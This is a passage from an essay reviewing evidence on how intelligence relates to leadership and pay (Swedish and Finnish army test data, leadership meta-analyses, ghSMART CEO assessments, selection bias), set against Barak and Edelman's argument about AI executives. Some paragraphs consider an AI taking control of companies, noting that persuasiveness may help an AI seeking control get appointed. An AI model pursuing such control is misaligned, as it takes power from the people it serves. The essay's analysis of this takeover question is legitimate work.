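Sweden tested men before military service and covered about 94% of them, while Finland tested men who had already begun their service and covered 80%. But coverage is about 85% throughout the top half of Finnish earners, so the missing men would have to be very unusual to create Finland's steep slope. Terviö also wonders whether Swedes who later became top earners took the test less seriously than other men, but there is no direct evidence for this.

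A real national difference remains possible, although Terviö couldn't think of an economic mechanism that would produce one. The Norwegian results agree with the Finnish ones, which makes Sweden look like the exception. The *European Sociological Review* published the Swedish paper and later, in June 2025, the Finnish and Norwegian one. Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) had by then posted a replication package in *tervio/steeper-at-the-top*, but no published reply or reanalysis of the Swedish data seems to have appeared by late 2026.

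The evidence so far leans only moderately against a general plateau, because Barak and Edelman's figures for company heads come from Sweden, the one country where researchers found a plateau. Even there, Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' pay rises nearly in a straight line with ability.

### Is there a point where more ability stops helping?

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) tested the common belief that extra intelligence makes no difference, or even does harm, above an IQ of about 120. It used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to compare ability in youth with later outcomes in work, education, health and social life. For each outcome, it checked whether a curve fitted the data better than a straight line.

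The link hardly ever flattened at the top. On average, fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained an extra 0.1% of the variation in outcomes, and most of the few larger bends did not reappear in other cohorts. Brown and colleagues found no threshold beyond which higher ability stopped helping, and no downside to it.

This is strong evidence against a threshold at 120. About 9% of people score above 120, which would be more than 4,000 people in these cohorts. It is much weaker evidence about IQs above 145, the range that interested Barak and Edelman, because a representative sample of this size would contain only about 65 such people. If returns flattened for those 65, the fit for everyone else would barely change. Very few people in any such cohort also go on to run a large organisation.

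### Leaders who are too clever for their followers

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) found that managers' leadership ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The study covered 379 mid-level managers, nearly all from seven multinational companies. People who worked with them, including followers, peers and superiors, rated how much each manager inspired people, set a direction and helped others do their work. The British Psychological Society reports that the decline was clear beyond an IQ of 128, but that very clever managers weren't more prone to harmful styles such as neglecting their teams.

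The researchers had predicted a peak from a theory that Simonton published in 1985. In this theory a leader can win over people who score lower, but only if they score within about one SD, because people further down can't follow the leader's reasoning. People who score higher are a threat, because they can pick holes in the leader's ideas. Let z be the leader's score in SDs above the group's average, and Φ(z) the share of the group scoring below z. The leader's net support is

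[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

The first bracket is the share of the group who score lower than the leader but can follow them, and the second is the share who score higher. The difference, or net support, is greatest when z = ½ + ln 2, about 1.2 SDs above the average. At that point 31% of the group can follow the leader and 12% score higher, so net support is 19%. For a leader two SDs above the average, it drops to 11%.

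Antonakis and colleagues assumed that the managers' subordinates had an average IQ of about 106. Adding 1.2 SD, or 18 points, gives a predicted peak of 124, and the peak they found did not differ significantly from it.

In this theory, the best IQ for a leader depends on the average IQ of the group. A leader whose group averages 115 should do best with an IQ of about 133. The theory assumes that problem-solving ability keeps rising with a leader's intelligence, but that followers increasingly fail to understand the solutions.

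Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for results. A team may admire a manager, or find them cold and confusing, whether or not the manager's strategy is working. Raters also judge the manager's current behaviour, while a long-term plan may take ten years to succeed or fail.

American presidents' overall performance rises with their intellectual brilliance, but the brightest entered office with the narrowest margins of victory, according to earlier work by Simonton that Antonakis and colleagues cite. They also quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". According to the University of Lausanne, Antonakis expects a very high IQ to be less of a problem in strategic roles, where people will judge a leader mainly on performance and targets.

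The peak at 120 therefore doesn't support the claim that intelligence has little value for strategy. It fits better with Barak and Edelman's separate doubt about whether a board would trust an AI chief executive whose plans nobody could follow. Such an AI might fail to get people to carry out even excellent plans, at least if it depended on their consent.

### What pay says about strategic skill

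Most top earners aren't strategists. In the Swedish records that Adams and colleagues used, the top 1% of men would be about 12,700 people, and only 148 men headed a large firm. The top 1% also includes specialist doctors, lawyers, bankers and owners of small businesses. The pay curve for the whole group could therefore rise or flatten even if the return to ability stayed the same among people who make ten-year plans.

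Pay also depends on things other than the quality of someone's work. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) found no evidence that talent in Swedish finance had improved as pay shot up, either on average or at the top. They concluded that finance workers were capturing growing rents, meaning pay above what it would take to attract equally able people. If such rents are common among top earners, average ability could level off at the top of the pay scale even if the most able people did much better work.

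Pay can also overstate how much ability improves performance. Employers may pay clever people more because they expect, perhaps wrongly, that they will perform better, or because a good degree impresses clients.

Pay is still useful evidence about what employers want. In Finland and Norway, average ability keeps rising with earnings right up to the top percentile, which would be surprising if employers there saw no use for ability beyond a moderate level. This is evidence against the idea that employers have found extra intelligence worthless in highly paid work. It is weaker evidence about company strategy, and very weak evidence about ability far above anything employers have had the chance to hire.

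Patents measure what people produce more directly. Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7% of men with the highest score on the visual and spatial part of the army test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. Barak and Edelman would expect this steep rise, since inventing is mostly a short-term goal in their sense. No country keeps a comparable register of long-term strategies and their outcomes.

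## How well does ability predict good leadership, compared with other traits?

Psychologists have no register of strategies and their outcomes, so they have mostly judged leaders by their colleagues' opinions, and sometimes by their teams' performance. By these measures, smarter leaders do somewhat better. Cognitive ability predicts leadership about as well as the more predictive personality traits, but no single trait predicts it very well.

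### Intelligence and personality

The meta-analysis *Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) averaged results from 151 samples. The correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.21 after correcting for measurement error, and 0.27 after also correcting for range restriction, which weakens a correlation when the people studied fall within a narrow band of ability.

Judge, Bono and colleagues (2002), in *Personality and Leadership*, had already pooled 222 correlations from 73 samples for the five broad traits that personality researchers usually measure. The table compares their results with the 0.21 for intelligence because neither set of figures is corrected for range restriction.

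| Trait | Correlation with leadership | How often the higher scorer of two is the better leader |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.31 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.28 | 59% |
| Emotional stability | 0.24 | 58% |
| Openness to experience | 0.24 | 58% |
| Intelligence | 0.21 | 57% |
| Agreeableness | 0.08 | 53% |

The last column converts each correlation, r, into the probability that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people is the better leader. If the trait and the quality of leadership both follow bell curves, this probability is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. A typical correlation of 0.25 gives 58%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

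The studies behind the table mix two outcomes, being seen as a leader and leading well. Extraverts may be more likely to be seen as leaders simply because they talk more. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) point out that the personality correlations for effectiveness alone range from 0.16 to 0.24 in size, so intelligence predicts effectiveness no worse than personality does. They add that no earlier review had tested the traits together. Some of each trait's apparent effect may therefore be due to another trait.

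The result for intelligence also depends on how effectiveness is measured. Scores on intelligence tests correlate at only 0.17 with ratings of a leader's effectiveness, but at 0.33 with objective measures such as the performance of the leader's group. That gap is roughly what we would expect if Antonakis and colleagues are right that followers stop appreciating very clever leaders. It also suggests that ratings, which make up most of this literature, understate ability's effect on results. Still, a group's measured output is very different from the outcome of a ten-year company strategy.

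### What a correlation of 0.25 leaves open

Ability can matter more to leadership than the 58% figure suggests, because that figure is for two randomly chosen people, who differ by only about 17 IQ points on average. If one leader is 30 points ahead of the other and the correlation is still 0.25, the abler one does better about 64% of the time.

As with executives' pay, ability can have a decent return even if luck and circumstances account for most of the differences in leaders' performance. In the bell-curve model, a correlation of 0.25 means that each additional SD of ability adds a quarter of an SD of performance, whether the leader starts at an IQ of 100 or 130, so the return is modest but doesn't diminish. Barak and Edelman's argument requires the return to shrink as ability rises, and a single correlation can't show whether it does.

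### The lower estimate for ordinary jobs

Psychologists used to think that cognitive ability predicted work performance much better than this. The standard figure was a correlation of 0.51, published by Schmidt and Hunter in 1998. Their estimate was 0.58 for managers and professionals, but only 0.23 for unskilled workers. If extra ability matters more in more complex jobs, that counts against the view that it stops being useful in top jobs.

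In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett and colleagues cut the general estimate of the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance from 0.51 to 0.31. The dispute is about how much to correct for range restriction. When employers hire only high scorers, the narrower range of scores lowers the measured correlation, so earlier researchers had adjusted the raw correlations upwards. They based the size of the adjustment on studies that tested applicants and then followed those who were hired. But most of the evidence came from studies of people already doing the job, whom employers had usually hired without using the test. Sackett and colleagues argued that these workers' scores vary nearly as much as applicants' do, so the adjustment was far too large for them.

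Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions, came out on top in the revised ranking, with a correlation of 0.42.

A later paper by Sackett and other colleagues, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2024), found an even lower correlation. Across 113 studies from this century, covering 40,740 workers, the correlation was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. If the true correlation is 0.51, the abler of two workers performs better 67% of the time. This falls to 60% if the correlation is 0.31 and 57% if it is 0.22.

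Oh, Le and Roth replied in 2023 that Sackett's team now corrected too little for the similarity among people already in a job. Employers choose people by education, experience and interviews, all somewhat related to ability, and workers who can't cope tend to leave. Workers can therefore be noticeably more alike in ability than applicants, even if nobody used a test to hire them. Ones and Viswesvaran made a similar objection the same year. Sackett and colleagues answered that such indirect selection weakens a correlation only slightly unless the hiring method is very strongly correlated with test scores.

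For ordinary jobs, Sackett and colleagues seem to have a stronger argument than their critics about the old estimate of 0.51, which applied one correction to studies it didn't fit. The critics' argument is stronger for executives, because someone who heads a large company has usually survived several rounds of promotion, each of which may have removed some of the less able candidates. The low modern estimates also come mostly from supervisors' ratings of people in ordinary jobs, so it would be a mistake to treat 0.22 as the return to ability in running a company.

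### Which chief executives made money for investors?

Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen (2012), in *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?*, had a more direct measure of good leadership. Private equity and venture capital firms often pay a consultancy called ghSMART to assess the current or prospective CEO of a company they are considering investing in. An interviewer spends four hours discussing the candidate's life from childhood onwards, asks for specific examples of their work in each job, and grades them on 30 characteristics. Kaplan and colleagues obtained the reports on 316 candidates from 2000 to 2006 and found out how well the 224 who got or kept the job had performed.

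The study used three measures of success. The best was the investors' assessment, but this was available for only 81 chief executives. The broadest covered 208 by adding public information, such as a profitable sale, a bankruptcy or favourable press coverage.

The table shows the percentage-point change in the chance of success associated with a one-step higher grade on a characteristic, such as an A instead of an A−. Buyout firms mostly buy established companies, while venture capital firms back young ones.

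| Characteristic | Buyouts, investors' verdict (32 heads) | Buyouts, broad measure (up to 88) | Venture capital, broad measure (up to 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | +51 | +19 | −2 |
| Proactiveness | +43 | +15 | +4 |
| Keeping commitments | +38 | +12 | −9 |
| Efficiency | +21 | +13 | −6 |
| Analytical skills | +15 | +5 | +1 |
| Brainpower | +12 | +4 | +5 |
| Strategic vision | +3 | +5 | +2 |
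| Persuasion | 0 | +5 | −1 |
| Teamwork | −21 | +4 | −8 |

In buyouts, the characteristics associated with success were mostly about getting things done. The top four in the table are statistically significant in both buyout columns. Persuasion, listening and teamwork had no reliable positive link with success in either buyouts or young companies, and teamwork was associated with worse results in young companies.

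Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the 30 grades to a few underlying factors. The main one, which they call general ability, reflects the fact that candidates who get good grades on one characteristic tend to get them on the others. Scoring one SD higher on this factor went with a chance of success about 28 percentage points higher in buyouts, but not in venture capital. A higher score on an execution factor, built from grades for traits such as speed, persistence and high standards, went with a chance of success 13 to 36 points higher in buyouts. The matching factor for interpersonal skill was not significantly related to success in buyouts.

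"General ability" in this study covers integrity, work ethic and calmness as well as quick thinking, so it is not the same as general intelligence. Efficiency contributes more to it than brainpower does. It may also partly reflect some interviewers giving more generous ratings than others, although adjusting for differences between interviewers changed the results little.

The brainpower grade is much closer to cognitive ability, because interviewers base it on school grades, admission test scores and how fast the candidate learns a new job. Its six links with success, across two kinds of company and three measures of success, were all positive, but none was significant at the 5% level. Converted into correlations, they range from roughly 0.1 to 0.3, much the same as in the leadership meta-analyses. With 32 chief executives, a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant, so the study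 could easily have missed an effect of the size found in the meta-analyses.

The very large figures for persistence are somewhat suspect for the same reason. Small samples tend to produce extreme estimates, and the effect shrinks from 51 points to 19 in the larger group of buyouts. Investors who had paid for a report praising someone's drive may also have judged that person's record more favorably.

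Good companies might also simply attract a certain type of executive. Kaplan and colleagues can't rule this out, but they found that the grades of candidates who were not hired didn't predict how the company did, as they should have if promising companies were just drawing promising applicants. This check is not strong, because only 39 of the companies had more than one candidate assessed.

### Boards hire for something slightly different

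*Are CEOs Different?* (Kaplan and Sorensen, 2021) extended the work to 2,603 assessments, including those of candidates for chief financial officer and other senior posts. Candidates for chief executive stood out for their general ability, and leaned towards execution over interpersonal skill, charisma over analysis, and strategy over detail. Candidates for other jobs who had this profile were more likely to become chief executives later, usually at companies where ghSMART had no part in the decision.

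However, the candidates hired as chief executives were better with people than those who were not hired. In Kaplan and Sorensen's 2017 working paper, an extra SD of general ability raised the likelihood of being hired by 24.8%, and a tilt of one SD towards interpersonal skill and away from execution raised it by 17.9%. A tilt towards strategic vision and brainpower, and away from detail, made no clear difference. In a book, two senior ghSMART executives drew the practical lesson that job candidates should work hard on seeming likeable.

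Kaplan and Sorensen put the two studies together and suggest that boards give interpersonal skill too much weight. This conflicts with the assumption in Barak and Edelman's footnote that companies wouldn't keep passing over the people who would run them best. The evidence that boards make this mistake is thin, since the half about performance comes from fewer than 100 buyouts, but the footnote offers no evidence about performance.

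Boards don't seem to value soft skills more than they used to, despite a widespread belief that they do. Other researchers had found that job descriptions for chief executives increasingly include social skills. But in *Have CEOs Changed?*, Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen (2024) studied more than 4,900 assessments up to 2019 and found that chief executives hired after the financial crisis were no more interpersonal than those hired before it. They were more analytical, less charismatic and more focused on detail.

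### The rising price of noncognitive ability

Pay is a less direct measure of results than those used in the ghSMART studies, but the pay data cover far more people. Lindqvist and Vestman (2011), in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, used the same Swedish army records as Adams and colleagues and found that men who are unemployed or earn very little tend to lack noncognitive ability, not cognitive ability. Cognitive ability is the stronger predictor of wages among skilled workers, and of earnings above the median.

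Managers may be an exception. In a 2009 version of Lindqvist and Vestman's paper, noncognitive ability appeared to be particularly important for men in managerial jobs. This fits with how strongly it predicts who becomes a company head. But among the company heads Adams and colleagues studied, cognitive and noncognitive ability were associated with similar increases in pay.

How researchers measure a trait affects how important it looks. Lindqvist and Vestman note in their March 2009 draft that the psychologist's interview predicts success at work substantially better than cognitive ability does, while personality questionnaires do not. The leadership meta-analysis relied heavily on questionnaires, so its figures for personality may be too low.

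The return to noncognitive ability in Sweden roughly doubled between 1992 and 2013, according to *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2022). The return to cognitive ability held fairly steady and then fell a little during the 2000s. Most of the rise in the noncognitive return came from the top of the wage distribution and from men with strong noncognitive ability moving into better-paid occupations. Edin and colleagues' 2017 discussion paper adds that noncognitive ability came to matter more for promotion to leadership positions.

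The trend was similar in Finland, where the value of cognitive skills fell and that of noncognitive skills rose between 2001 and 2015, according to Ramin Izadi and Joonas Tuhkuri's study of half a million men (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Evolving Returns to Personality*, 2025). The rise came from extraversion, while the return to conscientiousness stayed the same. Extraversion gained the most value among low earners and men on the edge of employment, whereas in Sweden the change came mainly from high earners.

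Employers pay more for skills that are scarce. Edin and colleagues think that firms increasingly need people who can coordinate work within and between workplaces, which would raise the wage premium for social skill even if clever employees were as productive as ever. A low wage premium for cognitive ability in one decade is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit on what intelligence can do, because it could partly reflect how many clever people and computers firms already had.

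### What "noncognitive" hides

In practice, "noncognitive ability" means whatever the written intelligence test left out, and much of that takes thought. Edin and colleagues describe the Swedish interview score as a measure of teamwork and leadership skill. In ghSMART's guidelines, candidates earn a high grade for listening by understanding what other people mean, and for persuasion by winning over people who were initially opposed. Working out what someone wants and which argument will persuade them requires processing information, even though the Swedish army's written test has no section on it.

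Noncognitive ability plays a large part in executive careers, which matters for Barak and Edelman's second premise, that IQ and similar scores approximate the main edge an AI would have over people. An AI could also be better than humans at reading and persuading people. If so, the importance of noncognitive ability would not count against an AI, and could count in its favour. Comparing doctors with company heads on the written test alone would then miss some of the AI's advantage as an executive.

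Other noncognitive traits would carry over to AI less directly. Working long hours is much harder for a person than for a computer program. Persistence and sound execution, which were most strongly linked to success in buyouts, are habits that an AI may or may not have, however well it reasons. Some of an executive's influence is also tied to them as a particular person, through old colleagues who owe them favours and a reputation built over 30 years. Height, which also helps men become company heads, presumably works through how other people react to it. An AI might find substitutes for these advantages, but we can't tell from data on human executives how good the substitutes would be.

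In the ghSMART results, social skill helped candidates get the job, but there is little sign that it helped them do the job well. A persuasive AI might therefore run a company no better than a blunter rival would, though it would have a better chance of being put in charge. For an AI trying to gain control, that may be more useful than running the company well.

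## How does selection distort the figures?

Nearly all the leaders in these studies had wanted the job and come through a long selection, in which boards, investors or voters picked them partly for their ability. Selection like this can make a useful trait look useless. Most of the distortions make cognitive ability seem less valuable than it is, which makes Barak and Edelman's argument look stronger than it should. But some of the distortions are small, and a few can make ability seem more valuable than it is.

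### What average should we expect?

Suppose a country has one top post for every 10,000 people and fills these posts with the people who rank highest on an index of suitability, which counts ability, drive, experience, charm and anything else that matters. Suppose too that each extra point of ability adds the same amount to suitability, so returns never diminish. If ability and suitability both follow a bell curve, the people appointed average 3.96 SD above the mean on the index. As with top earners earlier, multiplying this figure by the correlation between ability and suitability gives their average ability. At a correlation of 0.25, typical of the leadership studies, their average ability is 0.25 × 3.96, or about 1 SD above the mean, an IQ of 115.

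| Correlation of ability with suitability | Leaders' average IQ, one post per 10,000 people | Leaders' average IQ, one post per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 106 | 107 |
| 0.25 | 115 | 119 |
| 0.40 | 124 | 130 |
| 0.50 | 130 | 137 |
| 0.76 | 145 | 156 |

With one post per 10,000 people, post-holders would average the IQ of 145 that Barak and Edelman had in mind only if ability and suitability had a correlation of about 0.76. Ability would then account for 58% of the differences in suitability, more than everything else combined. At a correlation of 0.25, making the posts a hundred times scarcer would raise the average by only four IQ points.

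*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) explains why the people with the most of a useful trait often aren't the most successful. NBA players average about 6 feet 7 inches, yet many thousands of taller American men don't play in the league. Lewis imagines a world where wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and more of either always increases it. If only 10 people are 4 SD above the mean in intelligence, probably none of them is even 2 SD above the mean in conscientiousness. Around 500 people are 3 SD above the mean in intelligence, and a few of them will also be very conscientious. Those few end up richer than the 10 most intelligent people.

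The figure of one post per 10,000 people is close to the Swedish figure of about one large-firm head for every 8,600 men, found by Adams and colleagues. The heads' actual lead in cognitive ability is 1.04 SD. A linear relationship with a correlation of about 0.27, which is ordinary for this field, would produce that lead.

We can't tell from leaders' average IQ alone whether returns to ability diminish, because constant and diminishing returns can produce the same average. If each extra SD of ability multiplies a person's chance of a top post by 2.7, however able they already are, leaders average an IQ of 115. They also average 115 if each extra SD multiplies the chance by 4.5 up to an IQ of 120 and ability above that makes no difference.

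### What the spread of scores adds

In the imaginary country where ability always helps, leaders' scores vary about as much as everyone else's, but in the one where it stops helping at 120, their standard deviation is about 23% smaller than the population's.

The real heads' scores are bunched together. The last column of the table gives the rounded number of heads we would expect at each score if the line were straight and the average were the same as the real one.

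| Cognitive score | Men | Large-firm heads | Men per head | Heads expected from a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or lower | 446,000 | 1 | 446,000 | 9 |
| 5 | 283,000 | 11 | 26,000 | 16 |
| 6 | 219,000 | 34 | 6,500 | 23 |
| 7 | 165,000 | 45 | 3,700 | 30 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 32 | 3,100 | 32 |
| 9 | 53,000 | 25 | 2,100 | 39 |

The odds of heading a large firm rise all the way to the top score, but much faster at lower scores. They increase sevenfold between scores of 5 and 7, and only 1.7 times between 7 and 9. Chance would rarely produce a shortfall as large as 25 firm heads instead of 39. This slowdown supports Barak and Edelman's argument better than the average they relied on.

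The bend shows how ability relates to appointment, though, not to performance. Some 86% of the large-firm heads have a degree, compared with 26% of all men. A company that promotes only graduates will screen out most low scorers whether or not ability helps in the job. That alone could make the odds of appointment rise steeply up to a score of 6 or 7, so the appointment figures may overstate how useful moderate ability is to an executive. Above that score, the odds could flatten because extra ability adds little, because boards don't notice it, or because the cleverest men want other careers. The bend also fits the plateau in Swedish pay, but researchers did not find that plateau in Finland or Norway.

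### Correlations among people already in the job

Leaders resemble one another in ability, so range restriction weakens the correlations found among them. Pearson noticed the problem in 1903, and psychologists usually correct for it with a formula from 1949:

R = r / √(u² + r² − u²r²)

Here r is the correlation among the people studied, u is the SD of their ability divided by the population's SD, and R is the estimate for the whole population. For the correlation of 0.17 between intelligence test scores and ratings of leaders' effectiveness, if the leaders' SD is 0.7 of the population's, then u² is 0.49, r² is 0.029 and their product is 0.014. The sum under the root is 0.49 + 0.029 − 0.014 = 0.505, and its root is 0.71, so R is 0.17 / 0.71 = 0.24.

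A ratio of 0.7 is realistic for executives. In the records Adams and colleagues used, it is 0.63 for the heads of large firms and 0.73 for the heads of firms one size down. Those ratios would raise 0.17 to 0.26 and 0.23, respectively.

The formula is exact only if employers selected on the test score alone, and companies don't choose chief executives that way. *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (Le and Schmidt, 2006) describes the usual case, in which employers select on an unmeasured "suitability" made up of references, impressions and candidates' own choices. The formula then usually corrects too little, because part of every test score is chance. Selection narrows the differences in true ability but not the chance variation, so the true abilities of the people selected are more alike than their scores suggest.

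Le and Schmidt tested a newer procedure that allows for this. If nine tenths of the variation in test scores reflects real differences, the procedure raises the 0.24 in the example to about 0.28, partly because it also corrects for measurement error in the test. It assumes that suitability affects performance only through the ability tested, which is plainly untrue of executives, whose drive and experience matter directly. In simulations that broke this assumption, it was still more accurate than the older formula.

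Correction therefore makes a modest difference. At a correlation of 0.17, the abler of two people is the better leader 55% of the time, and at 0.28 it is 59%. Readers still need to know whether a figure is observed or corrected, because summaries differ in which they print. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* reports that the well-known 1998 summary of hiring methods printed only corrected values. The summary's 2022 replacement printed the observed values too.

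Uncorrected correlations understate the importance of ability, which favors Barak and Edelman's argument. Corrected correlations don't settle whether returns diminish, because both procedures assume a linear relationship and the correction would miss any change in slope among the very able.

Range restriction has less effect on slopes, such as the 13% higher pay associated with each extra SD of ability among company heads. When people are selected only on their test scores, narrowing the range of scores leaves the slope unchanged but reduces the share of variation in pay that ability explains. The small share of pay variation that the traits in the Swedish data explain is therefore a less reliable guide to the value of ability than the 13% figure.

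### Clever or charming

If ability and charm were unrelated in the population, and top posts depended equally on the two and on nothing else, the correlation between them among the top one in 10,000 people would be about −0.90. Anyone who got in without much charm must have had exceptional ability, and vice versa. Statisticians call this collider bias, a false or distorted relation between two traits that arises because people were selected on both.

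A study of these leaders that measured only ability would greatly underestimate its effect on performance. Suppose performance is ability plus charm. Each extra SD of ability adds one unit of performance in the population, but seems to add only a tenth of a unit among the leaders, because those with more ability have less charm on average.

Many things besides ability and charm affect who gets a top post. If ability and charm each correlate at 0.5 with suitability, the correlation between them among the most suitable one in 10,000 people is about −0.31. If each correlates at 0.25 with suitability, the correlation between them is only −0.06. Critics of Barak and Edelman therefore can't claim both that ability is only loosely linked to suitability, which explains the modest averages, and that there is a sharp trade-off between ability and charm among leaders.

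Ability can seem useless even when it is only loosely linked to suitability. The better boards are at choosing, the less ability seems to matter among the people they appoint. If boards could rank candidates perfectly by how well they will perform, everyone they appointed would be outstanding overall, and those who were less clever would make up for it in some other way. Ability might then correlate with performance at 0.25 in the whole population but at only 0.06 among the people appointed. A sample of 148 heads is too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.06 from zero.

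The 1949 formula doesn't help in this example because the leaders' abilities are spread almost as widely as everyone else's (the ratio of SDs is 0.97), so it leaves the 0.06 practically unchanged.

A researcher can correct this bias by measuring the other traits, such as charm and experience, and comparing leaders who match on them. Adams and colleagues do part of this by studying cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height together. They had no measure of connections or luck, so some of the bias probably remains in their figures on results. It again makes ability look less useful than it is, and it affects comparisons among leaders much more than it affects their average score.

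### Clever people who choose other careers

If the ablest people prefer medicine or science, company heads will score lower than they otherwise would, even if ability is extremely useful in running a company. Incentives may also draw able people elsewhere. A commenter on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* argued that if most jobs also need other skills, the incentives for intelligence will be strongest where a little more of it brings the greatest benefit. On this view, doctors outscore company heads because an extra IQ point is worth more in medicine, though it might still be worth a good deal in running a company.

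In Sweden, medicine can't have drawn away enough clever men to change the average IQ of large-firm heads much. About 2,600 of the roughly 53,000 men with the top cognitive score were doctors. If they had gone into business and become heads of large firms as often as other top scorers, they would have supplied about one more head. Adding the top-scoring engineers and lawyers brings the total to about six, and even if all six replaced average heads, the heads' average IQ would rise by less than one point.

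Lower managers provide stronger evidence that self-selection is not the whole explanation. They had chosen business careers, and for every large-firm head, more than 100 of them scored above the median large-firm head on the army's combined traits. Adams and colleagues accept that pressure, uncertainty and publicity deter some people from the top job, but these drawbacks would have to deter a very large share of the higher-scoring men to explain why so few of them reached it.

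Noncognitive ability is weighted most heavily in the combination, so many of these managers may have been no cleverer than the large-firm heads. The comparison therefore shows that there were plenty of promising candidates, but not that plenty of exceptionally clever people wanted the job. Self-selection probably lowers the heads' average cognitive ability a little, which makes cognitive ability look less useful in the role.

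### Better executives at troubled firms

Suppose that under an average chief executive, a healthy firm would earn 12% a year on its assets and a troubled firm would earn 4%. An able chief executive would add three percentage points at either firm. The troubled firm's board is more worried, so it hires the able one, and its return rises to 7%. The healthy firm keeps its average chief executive and still earns 12%. Anyone comparing the two executives would conclude that ability lowers a firm's return by five points, when it actually raises it by three.

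Adams and colleagues studied results by following the same firm under different CEOs, which is better because it removes lasting differences between firms, such as their industry. It doesn't remove temporary troubles. If a firm earned 12% in good years, ran into a crisis and then hired a more able CEO, it would still seem to do worse under that CEO. This could explain why the more able Swedish CEOs had slightly lower operating returns.

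Matching executives to firms by size causes a similar problem. More able executives tend to run larger firms, so if larger firms earn lower returns for other reasons, ability will seem to lower returns. Adams and colleagues note that in the equilibrium of an assignment model, where the most talented executives run the largest firms, talent and performance are unrelated.

Matching can also make ability look more valuable than it is. A firm with good prospects may attract the best candidates and then get results that almost anyone could have produced. So nobody can tell the direction of the bias without knowing why the firm and the executive chose each other. A positive result in Sweden would therefore also have been weak evidence.

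### Wouldn't companies hire cleverer people if it paid?

Barak and Edelman's footnote about pay responds to doubts about who gets the job, and the Swedish figures strengthen that response. The large firms have average assets of about 50 billion kronor, and their CEOs earn about 6.2 million a year. If one more standard deviation of cognitive ability brought a gain worth just 0.1% of the firm's assets, that would be 50 million kronor, eight times the CEO's annual income. A cognitive test costs almost nothing by comparison, and tens of thousands of men had the top score, but 123 of the 148 CEOs did not.

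A commenter on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* drew the opposite conclusion from the same pay. The commenter thought that if companies pay so much for chief executives who tend to be unusually clever, and whose skills carry over from one company to another, cognitive ability may have a major effect on how firms perform. High pay shows that boards think the choice of chief executive matters, but not which of the executive's qualities they are paying for.

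Even boards that chose perfectly would not necessarily appoint geniuses. In the model with one post per 10,000 people and a correlation of 0.25, only about one in 50 of the best-suited people has an IQ above 145. A board that insisted on such a score would reject the other 49, many of whom would do the job better than the remaining candidates. The heads chosen by perfect boards have an average IQ of 115, even though returns to ability never diminish in the model. The market defence, even if entirely right, therefore shows only that ability is one useful quality among many. Barak and Edelman need other evidence, such as the bend in the Swedish odds, to show that returns diminish.

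The defence also depends on boards recognising a good chief executive, and Barak and Edelman doubt that they can. They say there is very little evidence that talent for leadership is as measurable or transferable as talent for chess or mathematics. Steve Jobs had very different results at Apple and at NeXT, and it is hard to say even in hindsight whether Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, was a success. Barak and Edelman use this difficulty to argue that no sensible board would trust an AI chief executive. But if boards can't judge even the human chief executives they have already employed, the market does little to help them find better ones.

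Nobody seems to have tested directly how well boards judge the ability of candidates for the top job, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In the ghSMART studies of executives, boards seemed to give interpersonal skill too much weight. Adams and colleagues think the skills that make a chief executive are hard to measure, and that early luck, such as a valuable internship, can put someone so far ahead that a more talented but less experienced person can't catch up. They cite a 2009 model by Terviö of how markets can fail to discover talent.

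Cognitive ability is easier to observe than most executive skills, which supports Barak and Edelman's argument. A board could ask candidates for test results. Education alone is a rough guide, since its rank correlation with cognitive ability among Swedish company heads is only 0.40. But boards also see how candidates argue and how quickly they grasp a problem, so they can probably judge intelligence to some extent.

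It is more plausible that boards don't know how much intelligence is worth. The results in Adams and colleagues don't rule out a gain of about half a percentage point in annual return on assets per standard deviation of cognitive ability. At a firm with assets of 50 billion kronor, that would be 250 million kronor a year, about 40 times what the chief executive earns. Most of the firms in the study are much smaller, so the true effect at a large firm could be quite different. But a board sees only a handful of chief executives in a generation, each in different circumstances, and could easily miss an effect of this size. Companies might therefore undervalue ability for decades without anyone noticing.

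The defence is even weaker for politicians. No shareholder profits when a town elects a cleverer mayor, and voters have little reason to find out which candidate would govern best. The modest scores of Swedish mayors and members of parliament reflect what voters and parties look for, and perhaps who is willing to stand, but no market pressure pushes voters and parties to choose the best long-term planners.

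## What do random assignment and sudden absences reveal?

Assigning leaders at random removes much of the selection problem. Nobody seems to have done this with chief executives, but Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026), in *How do you identify a good manager?*, did it with 555 people, mostly graduate students, in a laboratory at the University of Essex. Their average age was 25. Managers who scored higher on a test of reasoning got more out of their teams. Other researchers have used illness and changes of chief executive to estimate how much chief executives matter in real companies, and they disagree.

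### Drawing lots for managers

Each team had a manager and two workers, who solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems on separate computers. Teams gained one point for each correct answer and lost half a point for each wrong one. The team's final score was its score on the weakest of the three kinds of problem, so extra work on a kind that was already ahead was wasted.

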